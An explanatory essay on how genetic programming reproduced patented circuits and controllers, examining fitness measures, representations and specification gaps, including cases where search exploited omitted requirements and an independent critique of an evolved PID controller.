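# What automated rediscovery of patented designs reveals about search-based optimizers and specification

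## How evolutionary search works and what counts as a rediscovery

In genetic programming, a computer generates a large population of random candidate designs, scores each one, and makes each new population by copying, altering and recombining the candidates that scored best in the last. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out the method in a 1992 book as an extension of the genetic algorithm, which John Holland had formalized in 1975. From the mid-1990s, Koza and his collaborators tried genetic programming on problems that inventors had already solved and patented.

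Two examples show how different the results of such searches can be. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, describes a search for an electrical filter that produced a circuit infringing George Campbell's 1917 patent, although the experimenters had supplied no filter theory. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes a search for a lens system. The resulting design met the formal specification and beat earlier computer-optimized designs by a factor of two, but it included a lens over 20 meters thick.

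Both runs used algorithms from the same family and kept whatever scored well. Much of the difference must therefore come from what the experimenters asked for, allowed and left out.

### One generation of genetic programming

Each candidate in genetic programming is a small computer program stored as a tree. The tutorial *Genetic Programming* (2011) gives an example that multiplies sin(y − x) by (2.3787 + x) if x is greater than 15.43, and by (√y · x/7.54) otherwise. The multiplication is at the top of the tree, the sine and the choice between the two expressions are on separate branches below it, and the variables and numbers are at the tips. Breeding depends on being able to replace a branch with another and still have a program that runs.

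Suppose the task is to find a formula that matches the curve x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and +1. The run begins with random trees, nearly all of them bad. The computer scores each tree by the area between its curve and the target curve, so smaller is better and zero is perfect. In practice, as *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* explains, the computer approximates that area from the errors at dozens or hundreds of points. Say the population includes x + 1, which scores 0.67, and x · (x·x + 1), which scores 2.67.

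The next step is selection, in which the computer draws parents at random but favors those with better scores, so the weaker of these two formulas could still be chosen. Crossover then takes two parents, picks a random point in each tree, and swaps the branches below those points. If the points are the 1 in the first formula and the bracket in the second, one child is x + (x·x + 1), which is exactly the target. The other child is x · 1, which scores 2.67, no better than the parent it came from. Most swaps help far less than this one.

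Mutation makes a random change to a randomly chosen part of a single parent. Reproduction copies a parent unchanged. Typical runs use crossover for about 90% of the population and reproduction for about 8%, leaving about 2% for mutation and everything else. The children become the new generation, the computer scores them, and the cycle repeats until some candidate is good enough or the experimenters stop the run.

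Real populations have thousands or millions of members. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues used 640,000 programs per generation. Each of 64 processors held a semi-isolated group of 10,000, and in each generation some high-scoring programs migrated to neighboring processors.

### Growing a circuit from a wire

That loop isn't specific to electronics, and it is hard to apply to circuits because the branches of a tree never rejoin, while current has to flow around a closed path. Koza's group solved this by evolving instructions for building a circuit. Each tree in the population is a set of instructions that the computer executes to turn a trivial starting circuit, which the group called an embryo, into a finished one.

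For a filter, the embryo is essentially a test fixture with a voltage source, a fixed resistor at the source, a fixed load resistor, a point where the simulator reads the output, and a plain wire (two or three in some problems). Only the wire can change. A marker, which Koza and colleagues call a writing head, shows which part of the growing circuit the next instruction will modify.

Some instructions create components. L turns the marked wire into an inductor and C turns it into a capacitor. Each carries a small branch of additions, subtractions and random constants between −1 and +1. The computer reads the result on a logarithmic scale to set the component's value within a range of ten orders of magnitude. Other instructions change the wiring. SERIES adds a copy of a component and a new piece of wire in a row with the original. PARALLEL does something similar, but places the parts side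 by side. Others connect the circuit to ground or join two distant points. END removes the marker, which stops growth at that spot.

A short recipe might start with L, which makes the wire an inductor. SERIES then turns that into two inductors, with a new wire in series with them. A ground instruction, applied to the new wire, adds more wire and a connection to ground. If C then puts a capacitor on the path to ground, the circuit is already a crude lowpass filter, with inductors along the signal's route and a capacitor leading off it. The recipe specifies both the topology (which components there are and how they connect) and the sizing (their values).

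Good circuits evolve gradually. SPICE, the standard simulation program that the group used, could not process most of the random circuits in the first generation. The best first-generation circuit in Koza's lowpass example had a single working part, a capacitor to ground. It filtered only a little, but that was enough to outscore the rest and leave descendants. Koza explains this simple start in terms of probability. A random circuit with four working parts needs all four in suitable places with values that suit one another, and the odds of that fall steeply with every part added. The method therefore depends on partial credit, because selection can build on half a filter only if it scores better than no filter.

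### The four parts of a specification

When a circuit has finished growing, the computer writes out a table of its components and connections and passes the table to the simulator. For the lowpass filter, SPICE calculated the output voltage at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100,000 Hz. The score was

F = Σ W(dᵢ, fᵢ) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the gap between the actual and the ideal voltage at frequency fᵢ. The ideal was 1 volt up to 1,000 Hz and 0 volts from 2,000 Hz upward, and the five points in between counted for nothing. The weight W was 1 where the gap was tolerable (30 millivolts in the range the filter should pass, 1 millivolt in the range it should block) and 10 where it was not.

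That sum is the fitness measure, and it captures quite well what a filter does to a signal. But no term in it depends on how many components the circuit uses, what they cost, or whether any supplier sells an inductor of the evolved value. If the designer cares about those things and nothing else in the set-up enforces them, they are omitted requirements. A measure can also reward the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues report a program-repair search in which the tests checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order. The search returned a program that always output an empty list.

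The specification is everything that tells the search what to look for and what to allow, so it includes constraints as well as the fitness measure. Koza and colleagues gave any circuit that SPICE could not simulate a penalty score of 100 million, which put it at the bottom of its generation. A more common problem is a missing constraint. The lens problem did not rule out a thickness of 20 meters, presumably because no optical designer would imagine needing to. Lehman and colleagues observe that experts often do not think to exclude solutions they would find ridiculous.

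The search scores candidates by their behavior in a simulator that stands in for the physical world, so the simulator's mistakes affect the scores. When William Punch worked with physicists on low-energy arrangements of carbon, the fitness measure came from a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search returned an arrangement with all the carbon atoms at a single point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

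The representation is the set of parts and operations from which the search can build, so it determines which designs are possible. The lowpass runs could use inductors and capacitors but not transistors, so they could not have produced a transistor filter. Koza stresses that many of the successful groups simply borrowed the formats engineers already used, such as the table of surfaces and glasses that lens designers call a prescription. The table contains no optics, so it helps the search less than it might seem to. But using it makes the results readable to engineers, and it means that the search works with the same kinds of parts as the human inventor did.

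Representation also affects how likely a search is to find each design, and a search can miss the human one because few of the possible settings produce it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light, partly to see whether a well-known textbook solution would emerge. Many of the robots reached the light by spinning. According to Lehman and colleagues, later analysis showed that an extremely large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook behavior needed a delicate balance that very few settings achieved. Spinning also coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual robots.

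### Patent claims and the outcomes of a run

To say that a search has rediscovered an invention, one needs some test of sameness, and patents supply a fairly strict one. A patent describes the invention and usually explains what it is good for, but its legal reach comes from the claims, a set of numbered sentences at the end. Each claim lists elements. Leaving some legal refinements aside, a device infringes if it contains every element of at least one claim. A claim might cover, say, a filter made of repeated sections, each with an inductor in the line and a capacitor across it. Another circuit might block the same frequencies through a different arrangement. It would achieve what the inventor achieved and fall outside the claim. (Campbell's patent expired decades before the genetic programming runs, so "infringe" in such a case means that the circuit would have infringed while the patent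 was in force.)

There is no reason to expect a search to produce a design covered by a patent's claims. A patent, as Koza puts it, is "merely a solution for a problem, but not the only solution", and it need not be the best one. Some evolved designs outside the claims used the patent's scientific principle in a structure that the claims' wording did not cover. Others did not resemble the inventor's solution at all.

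A run aimed at a patented invention can end in any of these ways:

| Outcome | Score | What the design is |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Misses the target | No usable design |
| Infringing match | Meets the target | A structure within the patent's claims |
| Functional match | Meets the target | A structure outside the claims that reaches the invention's performance goals |
| Exploit | Meets the target | A design that fails its purpose and scores well through a flaw or omission in the specification |

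Functional matches need the most care. A functional match meets the performance goals that the experimenters took from the patent and wrote into the score, but Koza grants that a fitness measure does not generally cover everything the inventor had in mind, consciously or otherwise. For example, the inventor may have considered the evolved arrangement and rejected it because it drifted with temperature, which a score based only on frequency response would not detect. A functional match may therefore fail a requirement that the score omits, and if that failure defeats the design's purpose, the design is really an exploit. A 20-meter lens is clearly an exploit and a filter with a couple of superfluous parts is clearly not, but many designs in between would need an engineer's judgment or a physical test.

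A functional match also doesn't have to be new, since it may reproduce another design that engineers already knew. An infringing match could have impractical component values, because a patent claim about how parts connect may leave those values open.

### The eight criteria and the Humies

Patents were only part of the yardstick that Koza proposed. In *Definition of "Human-Competitive"*, a web page from 2003, he complained that artificial intelligence researchers tended to demonstrate their methods on contrived toy problems of little interest to anyone else. He called a machine-made result human-competitive if it met at least one of eight criteria:

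- (A) it was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would be patentable today;
- (B) it equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science;
- (C) it equals or beats a result in an archive that an internationally recognized expert panel maintains;
- (D) it is publishable as new science regardless of its mechanical origin;
- (E) it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time;
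- (F) it equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when first discovered;
- (G) it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty;
- (H) it holds its own in, or wins, a regulated competition against people or human-written programs.

The criteria were meant to make the verdict independent of the people building the systems. A patent examiner in 1917, for example, had no stake in genetic programming. By 2010, Koza could list at least 76 results that met the standard. But the standard measures achievement, and several of the criteria do so by comparing a result with earlier work. None of them requires the evolved design to be one that anyone would want to build.

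Since 2004, the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference has held an annual competition for such results, called the Human-Competitive Awards, or Humies. The *Call For Entries* for 2027 offers $10,000 in prizes. Entrants submit work published in the reviewed literature in the past year, name the criteria they think it meets, and argue their case to a panel of judges.

For the 2026 competition, the organizers cut the eight criteria to four. The awards' page, *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, gives both lists. A result now has to be patentable today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, improve on the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty, or win a regulated competition. Equalling an earlier result is no longer enough. The organizers also removed the clause about past patents, so a program that arrived at Campbell's filter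 today could not enter on the basis of the 1917 patent.

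## Circuits: from the 1917 ladder filter to patents issued after 2000

In 1917, George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph patented what electrical engineers now call the ladder filter. Of the inventions that genetic programming has reproduced, it is among the easiest to analyze. The scores of a bare wire, a wire with one capacitor, and a small ladder can be worked out with simple arithmetic, and they largely explain why a search with no filter theory kept finding Campbell's arrangement.

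### Scoring a wire, a capacitor and a ladder

The lowpass score is a sum of voltage errors, in which any error beyond the tolerance is multiplied by ten. The circuit is tested at 101 frequencies evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Of these, 61 lie in the passband (the range the filter should let through) and 35 in the stopband (the range it should block). The other five don't count toward the score. The specification is demanding because the output has to fall from nearly a volt to a thousandth of a volt as the frequency doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz.

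If the fixed resistors at the source and the load are equal, a plain wire delivers half of the source's 2 volts to the output at every frequency. It makes no errors in the passband but 35 errors of 1 volt in the stopband, which give a score of 350 with the weight of 10. A broken wire blocks everything, so it makes 61 errors of 1 volt in the passband and scores 610.

Now connect a capacitor between the output and ground. A capacitor conducts better as frequency rises, so it drains away the high frequencies and leaves the low ones mostly alone. The output voltage at frequency f becomes

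V = 1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²), where f₀ = 1/(πRC)

Here C is the capacitance and R is the resistance of each fixed resistor. The best score, a total weighted error of roughly 59, comes when f₀ is about 800 Hz, which for 1,000-ohm resistors means a capacitor of about 0.4 microfarads. The circuit is still a poor filter, since it lets through 0.37 volts at 2,000 Hz, but its total error is one-sixth of the wire's. Even a capacitor of 0.03 microfarads, less than a tenth of the best size, scores about 198. Selection can therefore favor a capacitor in the right place before its value is right, and improve the value later.

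An inductor conducts worse as frequency rises. Placed in the signal's path, it produces exactly the same curve as the capacitor to ground and the same best score of 59. A capacitor in the path or an inductor to ground blocks low frequencies and lets high ones through, so both score worse than the wire. With one part to place, the two best-scoring arrangements are therefore the ones that make up a ladder.

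Adding parts in the same pattern keeps lowering the score:

| Circuit | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Broken wire | 610 |
| Plain wire | 350 |
| One capacitor to ground | 59 |
| One inductor in the path, one capacitor to ground | 21 |
| Three-part ladder | 10 |
| Evolved seven-rung ladder | 0.00781 |

The values for the two- and three-part ladders assume a standard textbook choice of components (the Butterworth design, which gives the flattest passband), so a search could do somewhat better with the same number of parts. The last row comes from an actual run. Its best circuit in generation 0 was the single capacitor to ground. By generation 32, after about 21 million candidate circuits, it had produced a ladder with seven rungs, each with an inductor in the path and a capacitor to ground. The ladder's voltage was acceptable at every frequency that counted, and Koza and colleagues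 checked the result in a second, commercial simulator. Koza counts the circuit as infringing Campbell's patent.

The hand calculation shows that error falls steadily from the wire to a small ladder, which explains how the search could get started without any knowledge of filters. It does not prove that error falls along every route to seven rungs, or that no other structure improves equally well. Crossover probably helps with the later steps, because it can move a branch of instructions that builds one good section into a program that already builds another.

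The evolved ladder also has more parts than it needs. It uses 14, but a Chebyshev filter, a standard ladder design that tolerates small ripples in the passband in exchange for a steeper drop, can meet the same tolerances with seven. The score encouraged the larger circuit because it kept improving with accuracy beyond the tolerances and did not penalize extra components. A circuit that only just met every tolerance would score about 1.9, where lower is better. The seven-part Chebyshev design would score roughly 0.4, about fifty times worse than the evolved ladder, but many engineers would prefer it because it is smaller.

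### Other filters, and what counted as a match

The highpass filter comes close to a controlled experiment because Koza and colleagues changed only the fitness measure, which now required the filter to block low frequencies and pass high ones. They kept the starting circuit, the available parts and the construction operations. In generation 27 of one run, the search produced a fully compliant ladder with the roles reversed, so that capacitors were in the signal path and inductors ran to ground. It had four capacitors and five inductors, and a score of 0.213. Engineers know this reversal well and can derive it from the equations for the two components, but nobody had given the program those equations. The reversal must therefore have come from the change in the fitness measure.

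The representation also matters, but it did not force every run toward a ladder. Many of the lowpass runs produced ladders, but one produced a "bridged T", which engineers also recognize and which also met the specification in full. Another run, in which the evolving programs could define a piece of circuit once and use it several times, produced the elliptic filter that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s. Cauer's design adds branches that resonate at chosen frequencies and nearly cancel the signal there, so its output falls more steeply than that of an ordinary ladder of the same order.

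Koza's group specified the performance of a fifth-order elliptic filter, so their standard was Cauer's invention. Yet many runs met that standard with Campbell's older structure. Borrowing the performance figures of a human design evidently did not restrict the search to that design.

The frequency of ladders also does not show that there were no other solutions to find. *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine*, a 1999 paper, starts by observing that a real design problem may include a non-technical requirement that the new design not have the key features of any earlier one. A company trying to work around a competitor's patent faces this requirement. The paper first describes a run that reinvented Campbell's filter, then shows that genetic programming can also generate novel solutions. The ladder was easy to reach under the original score, but an experimenter who wants a different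 design can specify that.

The match with Otto Zobel's 1925 patent was in how to divide up a problem. A crossover filter splits one input between two outputs, sending low frequencies to one and high frequencies to the other. In a loudspeaker, the low frequencies go to the woofer and the high frequencies to the tweeter. Zobel wanted to send ordinary telephone speech and higher-frequency "carrier" signals down the same long line and separate them at the receiving end. He split the line into two branches, with a lowpass filter on one and a highpass filter on the other.

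*Synthesis of a Crossover Filter*, a web page by Koza's group, describes an evolved circuit whose woofer and tweeter parts are not connected after a fork near the input. The woofer part is a three-rung ladder of the Campbell type. The fitness measure gave no credit for keeping the parts separate, and the group deliberately chose a neutral starting circuit. A single network serving both outputs would have been accepted if it had scored well enough.

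That supports the claim that the search found Zobel's decomposition on its own. But the problem had two outputs with opposite requirements, and a separate filter for each is a natural way to satisfy them. The separation also makes improvement easier, since a change to the woofer branch after the fork is less likely to spoil the tweeter. The group counted the result under two of the human-competitive criteria, because it had been patented in the past and was an achievement when first discovered. Koza also lists two standard building blocks from the same Zobel patent, the "constant K" section and the "M-derived half section", as separate rediscoveries.

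The comparison with Sidney Darlington's 1953 patent is looser still. Darlington, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, connected transistors so that the current from one controls the next, which multiplies their current gains. Koza reports that evolved amplifiers and other circuits contained a recognizable Darlington section, so the match covers a few components within a larger circuit. That is enough to infringe a patent on the section, because adding parts around an invention does not normally avoid infringement. But it is weaker evidence of convergence than the Campbell result, because a large circuit has many places where two transistors could connect in a familiar way.

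The construction operations may have made a Darlington section more likely, too. For amplifiers, Koza and colleagues included an operation that inserts a transistor with its collector (one of its three terminals) wired directly to the positive power supply. Two transistors inserted this way already share a collector connection, as the transistors in a Darlington pair do. The search still has to connect the emitter of one to the base of the other and keep the pair because it performs well, but it has fewer connections to find.

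### Six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001

The inventions above were decades old when the group began, and their structures were in electronics textbooks. Streeter, Keane and Koza (2002) tried newer ones in *Routine Duplication of Post-2000 Patented Inventions by Means of Genetic Programming*. They browsed patents for analog circuits issued after January 1, 2000, reasoning that recent patents represent current research that people consider important, and reported on five circuits. Koza, Keane and Streeter (2004) write in *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming* that the patents belonged to companies or university research institutions and that the runs worked from a high-level statement of what each circuit was for. The group added a sixth circuit in 2003.

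The experimenters found these six patents by browsing, not by random sampling, and presumably passed over inventions that their simulator could not model or whose purpose was hard to quantify. Success on the six therefore does not give a success rate for analog patents in general, though they do cover a fair range of jobs. The last column of the table below lists the minimum that a score for each job would have to measure.

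| Patent | Job of the circuit | What a score must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage balun (Lee, 2001) | Turn one signal into two of equal size and opposite phase | Size and phase of both outputs |
| Variable capacitor (Aytur, 2000) | Act as a capacitor whose value a digital code selects | Behavior at each digital setting |
| High-current load (Daun-Lindberg and Miller, 2001) | Draw a large, controlled current | Current drawn as the control changes |
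| Voltage-current converter (Ikeuchi and Tokuda, 2000) | Turn a voltage into a corresponding current | Output current over a range of inputs |
| Cubic function generator (Cipriani and Takeshian, 2000) | Produce the cube of its input | Error from the true cube over a range of inputs |
| Tunable active filter (Irvine and Kolb, 2001) | Filter a signal, with an adjustable cutoff frequency | Frequency response at several settings |

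These runs needed far more computing than the early filters did. According to Koza, each took about 80 hours, or around 10¹⁷ processor cycles, on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers that was nearly 70 times as powerful as the 64-processor machine. Streeter and colleagues also introduced four techniques that they believed made the search more efficient.

Genetic programming produced six circuits, each of which duplicated the function of one patented invention. Koza judged that only one of them, the circuit aimed at Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb's tunable filter, infringed its target patent, and that the other five fell outside the claims.

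Like Campbell's filter, the tunable filter has to pass some frequencies and block others. But inductors are bulky and inefficient on a chip, so an "integrated active" filter generally omits them and uses transistors to get a similar response from capacitors. The cutoff frequency also has to be adjustable by a control signal, because manufacturing variations shift it from chip to chip and some equipment needs different cutoffs at different times. In one common approach, the signal changes how strongly a transistor stage drives a capacitor. A stronger drive charges the capacitor faster, which raises the cutoff.

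The score therefore has to test a circuit's response at several control settings, which rules out many circuits that would pass a single test. A circuit with an excellent fixed response and no connection to the control, for example, would do well at one setting and fail at the others. Testing several settings may partly explain why the evolved circuit fell within Irvine and Kolb's claims, although a single match could also reflect how those claims were worded.

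Sang Gug Lee's balun (short for "balanced-unbalanced") turns one signal into a pair in which one output rises whenever the other falls. A single transistor can do this with a resistor on each side. The voltage on one side follows the input, the voltage on the other moves in the opposite direction, and equal resistors make the two movements about the same size. The transistor and both resistors sit in one chain across the power supply and share its voltage. When the supply is low, each gets little, so the outputs can't move as far before they distort.

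A score for a balun needs at least the size and phase of both outputs, and some measure of distortion if the copies are to be faithful. None of these quantities refers to a particular component or connection. A circuit can restore a missing half-volt of signal or correct a phase error in several places, and a correction in one place changes what the rest of the circuit has to do. The evolved balun performed the function of Lee's circuit and stayed outside Lee's claims. On the evidence of the score alone, it is as good an answer to the problem as an infringing circuit would have been. (Whether the evolved circuits would be practical to manufacture is a separate matter, and the chip industry had doubts.)

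All 11 of the group's full runs on the post-2000 patents succeeded. This count excludes debugging runs, which experimenters use to find mistakes in the set-up before a full run. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how reliably a finished set-up works, but it makes the count less helpful to someone with a new design problem, who would also have to do the debugging and might then discover that the fitness measure was rewarding the wrong thing. The sample is also small. If each run had an independent 76% chance of success, 11 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

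Still, the reliability is impressive, and it is consistent with the group's earlier work on six older circuit problems, in which Koza and colleagues got a satisfactory result on the first or second run every time. When they needed a second run, the first had produced something almost satisfactory. The figure of 11 out of 11 measures success in reproducing function, and most of those successes did not reproduce the inventor's structure.

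### Why a filter might leave less choice than an amplifier

Many runs produced Campbell's ladder, but the search's versions of five of the six newer circuits differed from the patented designs. This may be because there are fewer good designs for simple passive circuits, which contain no transistors or other amplifying parts.

In the lowpass filter runs, the component-creating operations could make an inductor or a capacitor, each with two terminals. A transistor has three terminals, and it matters how each is connected. For each type of transistor, Koza and colleagues provided 12 operations that differ in how they attach it to the growing circuit. There were 34 component-creating operations for an active circuit, compared with two for the filter. The 34 covered both transistor types, the versions with a fixed connection to power or ground, and the diodes, resistors and capacitors. A sequence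 of ten such operations has 1,024 possibilities for the filter and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for an active circuit, before counting choices of component values or changes to the wiring.

Active circuits also offer more ways to do the same job, although a larger space need not contain more good designs and nearly all of those sequences would produce useless circuits. A circuit for cubing a voltage could multiply the input by itself twice, or take its logarithm, triple it and convert back. It could also combine the natural curves of several transistors whose sum happens to approximate a cube over the required range. An engineer would probably find the first two easier to understand, but all three would get the same score if they were equally accurate.

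A passive filter, by contrast, has no amplifier to make up for a badly placed part. An inductor always passes low frequencies more easily than high ones, and a capacitor does the opposite. As the hand calculation above shows, helpful placements score much better than harmful ones, and repeating the helpful ones produces a ladder. A person experimenting with coils and capacitors would face the same constraints, which is a good reason to expect people and programs to arrive at similar filters.

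The early results fit this pattern quite well. Koza and colleagues name the human topology that each of their evolved filters resembles. Their square-root circuit had 36 transistors, two diodes and 12 resistors. They report that its output voltages were almost exactly right, but they name no matching human design. They describe their 60-decibel amplifier by its gain, bias and distortion. Koza's list of human-competitive results likewise cites Campbell's patent for the ladder filter but only "numerous patents" for the amplifiers and computational circuits.

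There are exceptions in both directions. The Darlington section and the Irvine and Kolb filter are matches that involve active circuits, while the lowpass runs produced three different structures from passive parts. The old and new patents also differ in more than circuit type. Campbell's patent covers a fundamental arrangement from early in the history of filters, and a great many circuits can contain it. By 2000 the obvious arrangements had long been public, so an inventor would often have had to claim a more specific combination, which a search is more likely to miss. The ladder may have matched because passive filters leave little choice of structure, because Campbell was early enough to patent something basic, or both. Separating the two explanations would take runs on passive circuits with narrow, recent patents, and none of the six post-2000 circuits is purely passive.

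## Controllers: PID, negative feedback and a newly patented tuning rule

A controller, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, measures a quantity, compares it with the desired value, and adjusts an input to close the gap. The system it controls is called the plant. Like Campbell's filter, controllers combine a few simple operations, and their basic patents are old. But a controller acts through a motor or a valve that can only move so far and so fast. If a specification omits those limits, the search can find designs that no real motor or valve could carry out.

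### Three terms and a score

The most common industrial controller is the PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u(t) = Kₚ·e(t) + Kᵢ·∫e(t)dt + K_d·de/dt

Here e(t) is the error, the gap between the wanted and the measured value, and u(t) is the signal the controller sends to the plant. The proportional term grows with the error. On its own it usually leaves a small permanent error, because it sends nothing once the error reaches zero and most plants need some input to stay where they are. The integral term removes this error by building up for as long as it persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it weakens the control signal as the plant nears the target and reduces overshoot. Choosing the three constants is called tuning.

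Koza's group scored controllers mainly by the integral of time-weighted absolute error, or ITAE:

ITAE = ∫ t·|e(t)| dt

An error two seconds into the test adds 20 times as much to the ITAE as an error of the same size after a tenth of a second. Some early error is unavoidable when the target jumps, so the ITAE mostly penalizes slow or oscillating responses. A response with the same shape but twice the speed has a quarter of the ITAE, because the time weights and the duration both halve.

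### A second derivative that nobody asked for

*Method and Apparatus for Automatic Synthesis Controllers* (Koza, Keane and colleagues, 2003) takes its first problem from a control textbook by Richard Dorf and Robert Bishop. The plant has two lags, so its output responds slowly to its input. Its formula is K/(1 + τs)², where K is the gain, τ is a time constant and s stands for differentiation. With K and τ both set to 1, the plant takes 3.9 seconds to reach 90% of its final value without a controller.

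The score had ten parts. Eight were ITAE tests lasting 9.6 seconds, in which the target jumped from zero to either 1 volt or 1 microvolt, K was 1 or 2, and τ was 0.5 or 1 second. Any overshoot above 2% counted tenfold. Of the other two, one tested stability after a very short spike, and one penalized controllers that responded to rapid variations in the target signal. A limiter kept the plant's input between −40 and +40 volts.

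Varying K and τ requires a controller to work on plants that differ slightly. In a related run, Koza and colleagues also cited the need to prevent an exploit they had foreseen, "pole elimination", in which a controller contains the exact mathematical inverse of a plant's lag. The inverse cancels the lag perfectly if the simulated plant never changes, but fails on a real plant that is slightly different.

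The best of the 66,000 random controllers in generation 0 scored 8.26, where lower is better. It contained an integrator followed by a differentiator, which cancelled each other out, leaving a filter that smoothed the target signal and an amplifier that multiplied the error by about 63. This is proportional control alone, and for K = 1 it leaves a permanent error of about 1.6%. By a rough hand calculation, the permanent errors account for about half of the score and the slow filter for most of the rest. A working integral term would therefore have improved the score immediately, much as a single capacitor did in the filter runs.

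The final controller appeared in generation 32, after 44.5 hours on 66 processors, and scored 0.1639. It had all three PID terms and a fourth that responded to the second derivative of the error. Koza lists it as a reinvention of the controller that Harry Jones of the Brown Instrument Company patented in 1942. The experimenters had not asked for a second derivative, but they had supplied a differentiator, and connecting two differentiators in series produces a second derivative.

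On average, the evolved controller's ITAE was 2.42 times lower than that of Dorf and Bishop's textbook design. Koza and colleagues also report that it settled in 32% of the textbook controller's time and suppressed disturbances at the plant's input 8.97 times better. They give its rise time as 71% of the textbook controller's, but their averages of 296 and 465 milliseconds give 64%.

Dorf and Bishop also designed for ITAE, but only after choosing a PID structure and deciding how strongly the controller should act. Their method takes a number ω that sets the speed of the response, in this case 8, and finds the constants that minimize ITAE at that speed. The evolved controller's proportional, integral and derivative constants are between 6 and 15 times larger than theirs, so the comparison was between the best design at a moderate speed and a design free to use up to 40 volts.

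### An independent simulation

Soltoggio (2004), in *A Comparison of Genetic Programming and Genetic Algorithms*, rebuilt both controllers in different software and then retuned the textbook one. The main change was to double ω to 16. Soltoggio also limited the integral term and tripled the gain on the feedback signal. These are the results for K = 1 and τ = 0.5:

| | Textbook PID | Evolved controller | Retuned PID |
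|---|---|---|---|
| ITAE (millivolt·s²) | 49.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Rise time (ms) | 391 | 239 | 210 |
| Settling time (ms) | 629 | 417 | 326 |
| Deviation under a disturbance (millivolts) | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Largest control signal (volts) | 8.6 | 19.4 | 36.0 |
| Fastest change in control signal (volts/s) | 460 | 1,927 | 8,761 |

The first two columns confirm the reported advantage almost exactly. The third suggests that the advantage came from stronger control action. Doubling the speed of the textbook design should cut its ITAE to about a quarter, or 12.3, and Soltoggio measured 13.5. A PID controller with no second derivative could therefore beat the evolved one once it was allowed a stronger control signal.

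In a shorter account, *A Case Study of GP and GAs*, Soltoggio concludes that the evolved controller "does not beat the text book controller as claimed". That is slightly overstated, because it did beat the published design in both Soltoggio's simulation and the original one. But the result is poor evidence that the search had found a better structure. The retuned PID controller isn't better in every respect either, since it works the plant harder than both rivals.

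Soltoggio's more serious objection is that the score omitted some requirements. It didn't limit how fast the control signal could change, and its frequency test covered noise in the target signal but not noise from the sensor. The evolved controller uses a second derivative, which greatly amplifies high-frequency noise. By the published formula, 1 millivolt of sensor noise at 100 Hz would make it demand about 490 volts, compared with about 7.5 volts for the textbook design. Soltoggio had to add a filter to simulate the controller. The controller kept its advantage with the filter in place, so an engineer could fix this flaw, but the specification should have included that requirement. The controller is thus an infringing match whose reported superiority depends partly on gaps in the specification.

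Soltoggio then used a genetic algorithm to tune 11 settings of a fixed PID structure with filters. This search did limit the control signal's rate of change, to 10,000 volts per second. The resulting signal swung between +40 and −40 volts as fast as that limit allowed. This is called bang-bang control, which moves a plant very fast but is hard on the machinery. With K = 2 and τ = 0.5, the ITAE was 2.8, against 19.9 for the evolved controller. But the score did not include disturbances this time, and a disturbance pushed the plant about four times as far off target.

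When Soltoggio added sensor noise to the simulation, the same algorithm found a much gentler design. The feedback gain fell from 3.2 to 0.95, the cutoff of the derivative filter fell by a factor of 18, and the control signal became smooth. The structure and the search method had not changed, so the improvement came from the specification.

Koza and colleagues had a more extreme result with a three-lag plant, where the score tested disturbances but dropped the frequency test. The best controller had an ITAE 7.2 times lower than that of a published PID controller and reduced the effect of a disturbance by a factor of about 43,000. But it multiplied its error signal by 300,000, so any error above 33 microvolts would drive the plant's input to its limit, 10 volts in this run. Many real sensors have more than 33 microvolts of noise, and with one of them the controller would spend much of its time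 swinging between its limits.

### The 1939 PID patent

Albert Callender and Allan Stevenson of Imperial Chemical Limited patented the PID controller in 1939. Keane, Yu and Koza matched it in *Automatic Synthesis of Both the Topology and Tuning* while trying to solve the broader problem of finding a single design that would work for six different plants by using measurements of each one. The plants came from two of the four families that Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund, who wrote a standard work on PID control, had called representative of industrial processes.

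The best design appeared in generation 217, after about 22 million candidates. It simplifies algebraically to exactly the three terms of a PID controller, which respond to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. This was not obvious from its original form, which had an internal loop that fed its output back into itself and constants involving logarithms and an exponential. The first claim of the 1939 patent covers a controller with the first two terms, and the third claim covers one that is "additionally controlled in conformity with the rate of such deviation".

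This result could be expected mathematically, because a controller that only scales, adds, integrates and differentiates one error signal outputs a sum of the error, its integrals and its derivatives. PID control keeps the three simplest terms of that sum. The search could also use lags, limiters and multipliers, so the result was not inevitable. Still, Callender and Stevenson's patent claims were broad, like Campbell's, which made them easier to match.

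Averaged over the six plants, the evolved controller's ITAE after a change of target was 58% of that of Åström and Hägglund's controller. Its ITAE after a disturbance was 91%, and its maximum sensitivity, for which a lower value means a larger safety margin against instability, was 85%. Keane and colleagues' fitness measure multiplied a penalty by 10 or 20 wherever a candidate did worse than Åström and Hägglund's controller, and it used the same six plants as the reported comparison. The evolved controller reduced noise less than Åström and Hägglund's on all six. Noise reduction beyond the target of 40 decibels did not improve the score, so on five of the plants the search could reduce it without worsening the score. On the sixth, it fell to 35 decibels, below the target.

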